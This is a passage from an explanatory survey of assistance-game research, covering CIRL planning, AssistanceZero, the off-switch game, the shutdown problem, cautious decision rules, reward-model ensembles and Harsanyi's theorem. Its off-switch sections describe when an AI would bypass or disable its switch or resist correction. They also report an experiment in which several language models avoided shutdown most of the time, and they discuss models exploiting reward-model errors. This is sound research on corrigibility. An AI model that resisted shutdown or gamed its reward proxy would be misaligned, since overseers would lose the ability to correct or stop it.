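The noisy-choice model can supply π_H. The best policy depends only on the current state and these probabilities, so the robot can discard the rest of the history. It also automatically accounts for the value of information, since an action that prompts a revealing response improves the robot's later actions.

The resulting plan is best only for the human policy that the designers assumed. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give a small example in which the assistant can only make suggestions. Going left earns the user 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where going right earns 1 and going left loses 1. An inexperienced user would go left at the start, but would pick at random if they reached the second choice.

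The best plan for the task itself is to go right twice. If the user accepts each suggestion with probability α, suggesting this plan earns (1 − α)/2 + α² on average. That is more than the 0.5 she would earn alone only if α is above 0.5. At α = 0.3 it earns 0.44, because she sometimes follows the first suggestion and then ignores the second. In Dieckow and Murena's simulations, assistants that estimated how users would respond did better, especially when users rarely took advice.

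If the human also adapts to the robot, the planner has to find both policies together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this problem also reduces to a POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human an instruction for every possible preference θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the number of options at each step as |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|. With three actions each and ten possible preferences, that is 177,147 options. The resulting robot policy is optimal only if the human always picks the optimal action, and designers can't program a person to follow the coordinator's instructions.

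### The paperclips and staples game

A game from the 2016 paper shows why a person might act differently when a robot is learning from her. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The human values *p* paperclips and *s* staples at θp + (1 − θ)s, where θ is the weight she puts on paperclips. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1.

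Russell works through the case θ = 0.49, with the values in dollars. The human slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples (worth $1.02) rather than one of each (worth $1.00). The table gives the totals after the robot responds.

| Human makes | Worth to her | Robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | $0.98 | 90 paperclips | $44.10 | $45.08 |
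| 1 of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |
| 2 staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |

Making one of each costs her two cents and gains her more than four dollars. The robot infers from this choice that she is nearly indifferent, so it makes more items in total. If she made two staples, the robot could not distinguish her from someone who had no use for paperclips.

Given the robot's three responses, two staples bring the human 92(1 − θ) in total, one of each brings 51, and two paperclips bring 92θ. One of each is at least as good as two staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which means θ ≥ 41/92, and at least as good as two paperclips when 51 ≥ 92θ, which means θ ≤ 51/92. She should therefore make one of each when the weight θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. If she ignored the robot, she would have a reason to make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

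The robot's responses must also be the best ones given how she chooses. The robot learns nothing more after her move, so it acts on the average θ given that move. If she makes two staples, θ is uniform between 0 and 41/92 and averages about 0.22. Ninety staples are then worth about 70, which is better than 50 of each, worth 50. If she makes one of each, θ averages 0.5, so 90 of either item are worth 45 and 50 of each are better. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

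The human can gain from this even with a simple robot. A robot that assumed she was ignoring it would infer θ = 0.5 from her choice of one of each and still make 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even when these are not the best way to do the task.

However, the signal helps for only about 11% of possible weights, and averaged over all weights, it raises the total from 69 to about 69.27. Teaching can matter more when the robot has more to learn. In a simulated navigation task, a human who ignored the robot's learning went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The robot learned more about a human's preferences when she visited several rewarding places.

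### Planning with an enormous number of goals

Most early work on assistance games used around ten or fewer possible preferences. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Each correct action by either player earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point.

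Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants to work with a fixed simulated human that imitated recorded players. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy towards actions that earned more reward. The basic PPO assistant did not help at all. The researchers think this was because it had to learn to predict the house and act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward that also depended on the human's moves. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

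AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the house and the human's next move from the history of play. Tree search then uses those predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and estimate where each would lead and how much reward it would bring.

The network gives a probability for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations, about 11,000 numbers in all, rather than a list of possible houses. These probabilities are enough to plan with because the score adds up block by block. If there is a 70% chance that an empty spot should hold stone, placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average.

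| With the imitation-based simulated human | Part of the goal built by the assistant | Human building actions |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 200 |
| Best PPO assistant | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |

The best PPO assistant was rewarded only for its own moves. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could encourage an assistant to stop a person from acting so that it can act instead. AssistanceZero did just as well using its trained network without tree search, so its lead did not come from extra computation during play.

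The choice of simulated human also mattered. A simulated human trained to maximise reward completed 79% of a house in three minutes, whereas real people completed 25%. One trained purely to imitate people completed only 9%, because its small errors built up. One that combined imitation with planning completed 26%. Assistants trained with models of this kind generally worked best with other simulated humans.

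Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections, so when someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

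This is good evidence that a system can plan while very uncertain about a goal. But the participants had a blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted to build and their goal did not change. The pantry's owner in the last section was much harder to help because his behaviour conflicted with what he wanted. The study also did not compare the system with an RLHF-trained assistant, since RLHF does not fit easily into a two-player building game.

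### What efficient learning can guarantee

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a fast algorithm can guarantee in a simpler game with many rounds. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward. The two have to learn a shared code so that the assistant can tell what each of her actions means.

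Suppose a drinks machine has two unlabelled buttons and can put one drink behind each. Ruth has six moods. Tea suits moods 1 to 3, coffee suits moods 4 to 6, and cocoa suits moods 2 to 5. Tea and coffee together cover all six. A machine that added one drink at a time, always choosing the one that covered the most new moods, would start with cocoa and cover only five.

Checking every pair is easy with two buttons, but with many buttons and drinks, finding the best set is a hard problem called *maximum coverage*. In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learner with a better guarantee in assistance games could solve Feige's problem. Such a learner can exist only if every problem whose solutions are quick to check also has a fast randomised algorithm (RP = NP), which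 is an open question.

The researchers also give algorithms that reach the 63% limit. Over T rounds, the players earn at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players agree beforehand on which sequences of human actions will stand for which assistant policies, the shortfall's growth drops to roughly √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two shortfalls after 10,000 rounds are 1,000 and 100 points. The 63% is a worst-case figure, and many games will allow much better results.

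The assistant's part is fairly simple. It runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action and needs to see only the action and the reward. The human's part is demanding because she has to know her preference in every round, work out what other actions would have earned, and follow an algorithm that changes her strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Ruth probably couldn't do this with the office heating. The running time also grows with the number of possible preferences, so the guarantee would be useless with 10^400 houses.

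Her preferences may change from round to round, but the sequence must be fixed before play begins. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, then in some games with three preferences and two human actions, any learners would lose at least a sixth of a point per round. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant whose actions change what the person wants.

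An assistant often can't directly observe the reward, because that would mean knowing how satisfied the person was. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) presents an algorithm for a helper that observes only the other player's actions. The algorithm provably converges to optimal policies without inferring the objective. The proof requires the cost function to change smoothly and to slope steeply enough wherever it is above its minimum, so that the algorithm can't get stuck at a false low point. Many human preferences may not meet these conditions.

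### Settling the goal in one move

Some assistance games are much easier, because one human action can reveal the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a building task that starts with two stacked blocks, to which the human and the robot each add one. A square needs both new blocks at the side, while an L needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

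Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that the human wants the square, and she places a block at the side. A naive robot assumes that she acts as though she were alone. Someone who wants the square would always start at the side, but someone who wants the L could start with either block, so she would start at the side half the time. The probability of the square becomes

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

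The robot still rates the L as more likely, so it puts its block on top and finishes the L. If she had started on top, it would have concluded that she wanted the L and placed its block at the side, so she can't get the square either way. This happens whenever the robot's starting probability for the square is below one third, however rational it assumes her to be.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method has the robot imagine a human who anticipates this naive robot, and who allows for it to make occasional mistakes. With β = 1 for the naive robot's choices, the human can expect these points:

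| What she wants | Starting at the side | Starting on top |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the L now has a reason to start by placing a block on top, since the naive robot would then be more likely to finish the shape correctly. Because the two goals call for different first moves, the improved robot treats a block at the side as a sign of the square and a block on top as a sign of the L. If the human follows this convention perfectly, the human and robot always finish the right shape, whatever the robot's starting probabilities.

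One round of this reasoning solves the game exactly if every goal has its own distinct signals and signalling does not reduce the reward. The calculation then takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. The paperclips game does not meet these conditions. With θ = 0.49, a human and a robot who both knew her weight could earn $51.02 by making two staples and then 50 paperclips and 50 staples, but they earn only $51.00 when she has to signal it.

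The method assumes a highly rational person who chooses her actions with the robot's reasoning in mind. Someone who wants the L and doesn't know the code may well start at the side, since either block is a correct first move for her. The robot would then confidently build the square, whereas the naive robot would have finished the L. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot, even with an inaccurate model of the person, responds more to what people do and so gives them more control over the result. That is an advantage for someone who has learned how the robot interprets her actions, but a first-time user could get the wrong shape and not know why.

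## Deferring to correction and guarding against a wrong estimate

A person who sees a robot building the wrong shape will want to switch it off. A robot that is sure of its goal has a reason to prevent this, since it can't finish the shape once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the goal can remove that reason.

### The off-switch argument

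In their game, a robot is considering one act, which is worth U to the human. It can act at once, bypassing her off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the act and wait while she either allows it or switches the robot off. The argument has four premises:

- The robot cares only about the human's utility.
- The human knows whether the act is good for her, and allows it exactly when U is at least 0.
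- Waiting is free.
- The robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

Acting at once has an expected utility of E[U], so the best the robot can do without her is max(E[U], 0). If it waits, she gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both averages:

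E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. This is an example of the value of information, where the human's decision provides the information.

In one of Russell's examples, an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, here called Ruth. It thinks the booking's utility to her, U, is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If the assistant waits for her decision, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once, because Ruth can prevent bad bookings.

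The argument depends on her decision being connected to U. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to protect the switch.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now let Ruth give the wrong answer with probability *e*, whatever the value of U. When she errs, she rejects good hotels and approves bad ones, which is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Waiting is then worth

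(1 − e) × 18 + e × (−8) = 18 − 26e.

This falls below 10 once *e* exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31, so the assistant does better by ignoring Ruth only if she is wrong more than about 31% of the time.

The margin can be far smaller. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers a case where U is uniform from −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90% sure that Ruth will like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so the assistant books without asking if the error rate *e* is above about 1.2%. In general, a robot inclined to act should wait only if *e* is below L/(G + L), where G = E[max(U, 0)] is the average gain from good acts and L = E[max(−U, 0)] is the average loss from bad ones. As the robot becomes more confident that the act is good, L shrinks and so does the error rate it will tolerate.

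It is harsh to assume that errors are independent of U, because people seldom make mistakes about things that matter a lot to them. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 0.1, Ruth would err in about 14% of the original hotel decisions, mostly when U was close to zero. Waiting would be worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 if she made the same number of errors at random. But some people do make serious mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

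A robot that is certain what its user wants has no tolerance for her errors. If it is sure that U = 10 and thinks she errs 1% of the time, waiting for her is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 10, so it acts. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is only boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain about what she wants if it is to refrain from disabling its off switch.

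Neth agrees that the assistant would want to hear what Ruth says, but points out that it wouldn't necessarily obey her. With a 2% error rate in his example, the assistant would lose nothing by listening, since it would book the hotel whatever she said. Ignoring her answer might be sensible if the assistant's prior were reasonable. But the off-switch argument was appealing because designers would not have to get a robot's objective exactly right, and now they have to get its prior right.

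### When the human lacks information

Ruth may also know less than the machine. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes code to delete a user's files. The code works with only one of two operating systems, the old or the new. The assistant knows which system its code works with, while the user knows only which system she has. All four combinations are equally likely.

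| User's system | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old-style code without asking and waits only with new-style code, the average rises to 7/4, because old-style code now also runs on the old system, where it is worth 3. So an assistant that shares the user's goals can have a reason to bypass her even though she is perfectly rational.

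The assistant could remedy this by telling her what it has written. She would then allow only the two matching combinations, for an average of 2, and it could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that complete communication lets the assistant always defer, but that limited communication can make it defer less than it would with no communication. Giving the human more information can also make the assistant defer less.

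### When waiting is costly

In Ruth's first hotel decision, asking is worthwhile if the burden of asking is less than 8 units. In Neth's version, the limit is only half a unit, which a slight annoyance would exceed. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, describe a household robot that would be safe but practically useless because it asks whether to shut off before picking up each mug. They conclude that an optimal robot will sometimes act without asking, though it may still shut down when someone tells it to.

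Repeated decisions can also give a robot a reason to ignore a shutdown command. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible acts. It proposes the first act, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot can conclude that the first act is bad, but the second might still be good in the remaining 99 rounds, so it stays on. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third response, "wait", which rejects the act without ending the game. If she chooses "off" when she could have chosen "wait", the robot can infer that nothing it could do later would help.

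Competition can also make waiting a disadvantage. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether machines that would each defer when alone still defer when together. If two rival countries each expect the other's system to act without consulting anyone, either may lose by waiting for human approval.

### When the machine has learned all it can

Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer only while the human can tell it something it doesn't already know. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a capable machine would do better to avoid shutdown, learn what people want by observing them, and then pursue that. If Ruth errs 10% of the time, waiting for her verdict on the hotel is worth 15.4, but an assistant that disabled the switch and worked out U exactly from her past trips would get 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation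 of their game, in which the off switch is the only source of information about U.

If the assistant has correctly worked out what Ruth wants, its refusal to defer does her no harm, and in this case she gains 2.6. The danger is that it becomes confident of something false. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about biases and goals shows that this could happen even with unlimited data, because the system's assumptions determine what it concludes from behaviour. Arbital's objection is therefore strongest as a warning about the prior. A machine that will eventually settle on the wrong utility function, and can foresee that it will stop deferring, has a reason to resist correction from the start.

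Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, builds such a case from a single programming error. A risky act is worth 2 to the human if a hidden parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, with equal probability. A safe act is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers get a sign wrong, which makes the robot value the risky act at 2 or +54, depending on θ. The robot is uncertain about θ, but a faulty robot prefers the risky act for either value, so nothing the human says can change its choice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which gives an expected loss of 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, no policy of hers makes the robot worth using, and adding an off switch that the robot can choose to ignore does not help.

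Carey's alternative is to hard-code obedience to the shutdown command. The human can then order the safe act and follow it with a shutdown command, which gets her 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. Programmers can check one small module more easily than an entire prior. But the protection fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this, because a large reward makes it seek shutdown, and any small benefit from removing the switch can outweigh a reward that leaves it indifferent.

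Designers also can't simply make the robot extremely uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy report of its user's utility. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the report's actual accuracy. Exaggerating its uncertainty made it defer more but help less, and value fell more sharply when it had more actions to choose from.

### Giving shutdown its own priority

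Other researchers want to structure the machine's preferences so that it is willing to shut down. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to get their shutdown button pressed or keep it from being pressed. Roughly, an agent that prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed will act to keep it unpressed.

One way out is to give an agent incomplete preferences, so that it prefers one future to another only if both last equally long. It would then have no reason to make a short future longer. As with Ruth's two job offers, a small bonus added to either the short or the long future would not make the agent prefer it. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave approximately like this in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to prolong the game. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting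 the shutdown problem*, objects that the agents choose at random between short and long games even when the long game offers far more coins, so their loss in performance has no upper limit.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes a different case for incompleteness, based on the human's preferences. Labellers who compare two of a language model's answers usually have to pick one, even if they find them incomparable, and they may pick differently the next time. A system that assumes complete preferences will interpret the reversals as mistakes, and the more mistakes it expects from people, the less reason it has to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues would let people decline to choose, and would fit several utility functions at once. Two options are incomparable when one function favours the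 first and another favours the second.

This seems right but incomplete. A system that mistakes a hard choice for carelessness will trust people less than it should. However, a person who finds two options incomparable still has to decide whether to press the switch, and the system still needs a rule for what to do if she declines.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions *lexical priority*, meaning that the machine obeys them before considering its task, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobedience. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks separate objectives in this way. It proves that no single reward function can meet all the standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment where the machine can rewrite its own rewards. Absolute priority has risks, since a car that obeyed every shutdown command instantly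 could stop in the fast lane.

Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as such theorems suggest. Thornley's agent decides about the button before anyone has asked it to shut down. A request would be evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cared about people would take it into account. Thorstad also discusses a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models maths problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were told to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to shut down. This suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance, although nothing serious was at stake in the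 task.

### Cautious decision rules

When a machine can't ask, or can't trust the answer, it may still be able to choose an act that does tolerably well under every plausible hypothesis. Suppose that the first of two hypotheses about Ruth's utility has a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Act A is worth 100 if the first is true and −80 if the second is. Act B is worth 5 or 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. Besides expected value, there are three common rules:

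- *Maximin* chooses the act whose worst outcome is best.
- *Minimax regret* looks at how far each act falls short of the best act under each hypothesis, and chooses the act whose largest shortfall is smallest.
- *Worst-tail averaging*, also known as conditional value at risk, chooses the act with the best average over its worst outcomes, here the worst 20%.

| Act | If first is true | If second is true | Expected value | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Average of worst 20% |
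|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −80 | **64** | −80 | **90** | −80 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 6 | **5** | 95 | **5** |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A is the best option under expected value and minimax regret, while B is the best under maximin and worst-tail averaging. Under minimax regret, a missed gain of 95 counts as worse than a shortfall of 90, even though most of that shortfall is an actual loss and the rule is often described as cautious.

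Each rule has a weakness. Maximin ignores probabilities, so it would still choose B if the second hypothesis had a one-in-a-million chance of being true. A designer using it has to decide which hypotheses are too far-fetched to include. Minimax regret can change its choice when the machine gains an option that the rule would never choose. If the new option were worth −100 under the first hypothesis and 30 under the second, A's largest regret would rise to 110 and the rule would switch to B. Worst-tail averaging depends on the size of the tail. If it uses the worst 50% instead of the worst 20%, A scores 28 and the rule chooses A.

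Caution can also weaken the case for deferring. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its probabilities correctly. Neth argues that real machines may meet neither condition. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, and an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may rationally avoid information because it could be misleading.

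The acts in the table show how. Suppose a machine that averages its worst 20% can ask Ruth which hypothesis is true, at no cost, and her answer is right 90% of the time. If she says the first, the probability of the second falls below 3%, A's score rises to about 76, and the machine will choose A. If she says the second, it will choose B. Before asking, it can foresee a 2% chance of losing 80, an 8% chance of gaining 5, an 18% chance of gaining 10 and a 72% chance of gaining 100. The average of the worst 20% is

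(0.02 × (−80) + 0.08 × 5 + 0.10 × 10) / 0.20 = −1.

Choosing B without asking scores 5, so the machine won't ask, even though asking would give an expected value of 72.6, compared with 6 for B. If Ruth's answer were perfectly reliable, asking would score 10 and the machine would ask.

Designers could respond by building only machines that maximise expected utility. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but sees a real drawback, because many people are cautious and would want a machine acting for them to be cautious too. A machine could avoid some of the trouble by using expected value to decide whether to ask, and a cautious rule only for acts it can't reverse.

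### Objectives that leave something out

All of these rules compare only the hypotheses the designers included. If every hypothesis omits something Ruth cares about, caution across them will not protect it. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives general conditions under which optimising a fixed measure of what a person wants leads to arbitrarily large losses. The main conditions are that the measure omits something that matters to the person and that the omitted thing draws on the same resources as the things the measure includes.

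Suppose a ventilation system divides ten units of power between warming the air in Ruth's office and bringing in fresh air. If *h* units go to heat and the rest to fresh air, her utility is ln(h) + ln(10 − h), so the first units of each matter most. The system's stated objective, or *proxy*, counts only heat.

| Units for heat | Units for fresh air | Ruth's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 |
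| 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.6 |

At first, following the proxy helps her because the room was too cold. Beyond five units, every improvement in the proxy makes her worse off, and her utility falls without limit as the fresh air runs out. A weak optimiser might stop at six units and look like a success. Hadfield-Menell identifies two theoretical remedies: limiting how much the system changes and letting people keep revising the objective. In this example, revising it at five units would be enough.

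*Inverse reward design* addresses the same problem by treating the stated objective as evidence about what the designers want. The system infers which true objectives would have led them to choose this proxy, given the environment they had in mind. It can calculate the probabilities with the noisy-choice model, in which designers are more likely to state an objective if it produces good behaviour in that environment.

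Suppose the designers could have told the ventilation system to count heat alone or both heat and fresh air. Before reading their instruction, the system assigns a 50% probability to the designers caring about fresh air. If they tested it in a sealed office, the wrong instruction would have made its behaviour worth two units less to them. At β = 1, designers who cared about fresh air would have written "heat alone" with probability 12%, and those who didn't care would have done so with probability 88%. After reading "heat alone", the system can be fairly sure that fresh air doesn't matter to them.

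But if they tested it in a draughty old building, with plenty of fresh air whatever the system did, both instructions would have worked equally well. The words "heat alone" are then no evidence about the value of fresh air, and the probability stays at 50%. When someone installs the system in a sealed building, it should ask or use a cautious rule instead of shutting the vents. The method still requires that the system can represent fresh air and has an accurate account of where the designers tested their objective.

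Reward models for language models are also proxies, and a language model trained heavily to maximize a reward model's score can learn to give answers that score well but people dislike. Researchers have tried to prevent this with *ensembles*, groups of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. These reward models tend to disagree about unfamiliar answers. Training can use the lowest score in the group, which is maximin applied to reward models, or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement.

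Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested both cautious methods in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement. When the system generated many answers and picked the one with the highest score, the methods almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning they always reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it without loss of performance.

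Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Ensembles worked better than single reward models, especially when their members had been pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text). But language models still learned to exploit errors that all the members shared. Taking the lowest score does not protect against an answer that every reward model overrates, just as averaging several objectives that only measure heat would not keep the air in Ruth's office fresh.

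## Adding up utilities and comparing them between people

The software that serves Ruth, Omar and Lena could add their utilities, hold a vote or protect whoever is worst off, and each rule gave a different temperature. The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. He derived the sum from premises that don't mention adding.

### Harsanyi's theorem

There are four premises:

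- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The group's ranking of gambles satisfies the same axioms.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities, and so does the group.
- The Pareto condition holds. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the group ranks it at least as high. If someone also strictly prefers it, the group ranks it higher.

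The axioms require a ranking of gambles to cover every pair, be transitive and have no sudden jumps as probabilities change. They also require *independence*, which means that if one gamble is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third into both does not change which is better.

Given these premises, the group must rank gambles by the expected value of

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' utility functions and the weights w₁ to wₙ are positive.

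In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain why using an example with two people, Ann and Bob. Each person's utility runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. The group's utility is 0 when both get their worst outcome and 1 when both get their best. W(a, b) is the group's utility when Ann's utility is *a* and Bob's is *b*.

Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann *a* and Bob *b*, and tails gives both their worst. In the second, heads gives Ann *a* and Bob his worst, and tails gives Ann her worst and Bob *b*. Ann has an even chance of *a* or 0 in both, and Bob has an even chance of *b* or 0, so neither minds which toss they face. By the Pareto condition, the group can't mind either:

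½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b).

Since W(0, 0) is 0, W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). If *a* is 0.7, Ann is indifferent between her outcome and a 70% chance of her best one. Bob gets his worst either way, so the group must be indifferent too, which means that W(0.7, 0) = 0.7 × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to any other value and to Bob. Writing w_A for W(1, 0) and w_B for W(0, 1), we get

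W(a, b) = w_A × a + w_B × b.

This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob. The theorem also holds without that assumption, but several sets of weights may then fit the same ranking.

The theorem rules out some attractive alternatives, such as scoring each outcome by the lowest utility anyone gets from it. Suppose one setting gives Ruth 10 and Omar 0, another gives Ruth 0 and Omar 10, and a compromise gives each of them 4. Under this rule, the group would score the compromise at 4 and a coin toss between the other two settings at 0. But the toss has an expected utility of 5 for each of them, so the group would choose the compromise even though both people prefer the toss.

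### Whether the numbers measure welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities, which represent preferences between gambles, may not measure the welfare that utilitarians want to add up. Suppose Bob has chronic back pain and thinks ten years with it would be as good as eight years without it, which suggests that a year in pain is worth 0.8 of a healthy year. He would accept up to a 10% risk of death for a cure, which puts the utility of living with the pain at 0.9 on a scale from death (0) to full health (1). If he is just cautious about risking death, 0.8 may be the better measure of his welfare, although it assumes that welfare adds up over the years.

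The difference between utility and welfare can change what the group should do. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. If Ann and Bob each get five units of welfare, their total utility is 4.47. If one gets ten and the other gets none, it is 3.16. Maximising total utility therefore favours the equal split, although total welfare is ten in both cases. This is *prioritarianism*, the view that gains in welfare matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

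Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but still think the theorem is important, because it links attitudes toward inequality with attitudes toward risk. The square root that makes the group prefer an equal split also makes each person prefer five units for certain over an even chance of ten or none. To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi would need to show that a gamble is better for someone whenever its expected welfare is higher. That claim seems implausible, since it would often be reasonable to turn down a gamble that could either double one's welfare or wipe it out.

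Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend Harsanyi by assuming that the utilitarian ranking of risk-free outcomes can be extended to gambles while meeting the theorem's conditions. Anyone who meets those conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. But no such extension exists in the square-root case, so a critic who takes that case seriously will reject the assumption.

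Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that the dispute is about words. She suggests that "welfare" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give it one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate her view with boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could refer to height or volume. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that he and Sen had ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but he found the reply based on it unsatisfying.

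A system whose job is to satisfy preferences may not need a separate measure of welfare, but the objection still matters when the system compares people. Suppose Ann and Bob both value a full day of a gardener's help at 1 and no help at 0. Ann is cautious about gambles and values half a day at 0.7, while Bob values it at 0.5. If only half a day is available, a system that maximizes the sum of these values gives it to Ann, perhaps only because she dislikes gambling. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), Harsanyi notes that Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls both made this kind of complaint, holding that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance.

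### Fair lotteries

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued against requiring a group's ranking to satisfy independence. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally cold and there is one heater. The group is indifferent about which of them gets it. Independence then implies that tossing a coin for the heater is no better than giving it to Ann. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Bradley and Stefánsson describe the same intuition about two patients with equal claims to a kidney.

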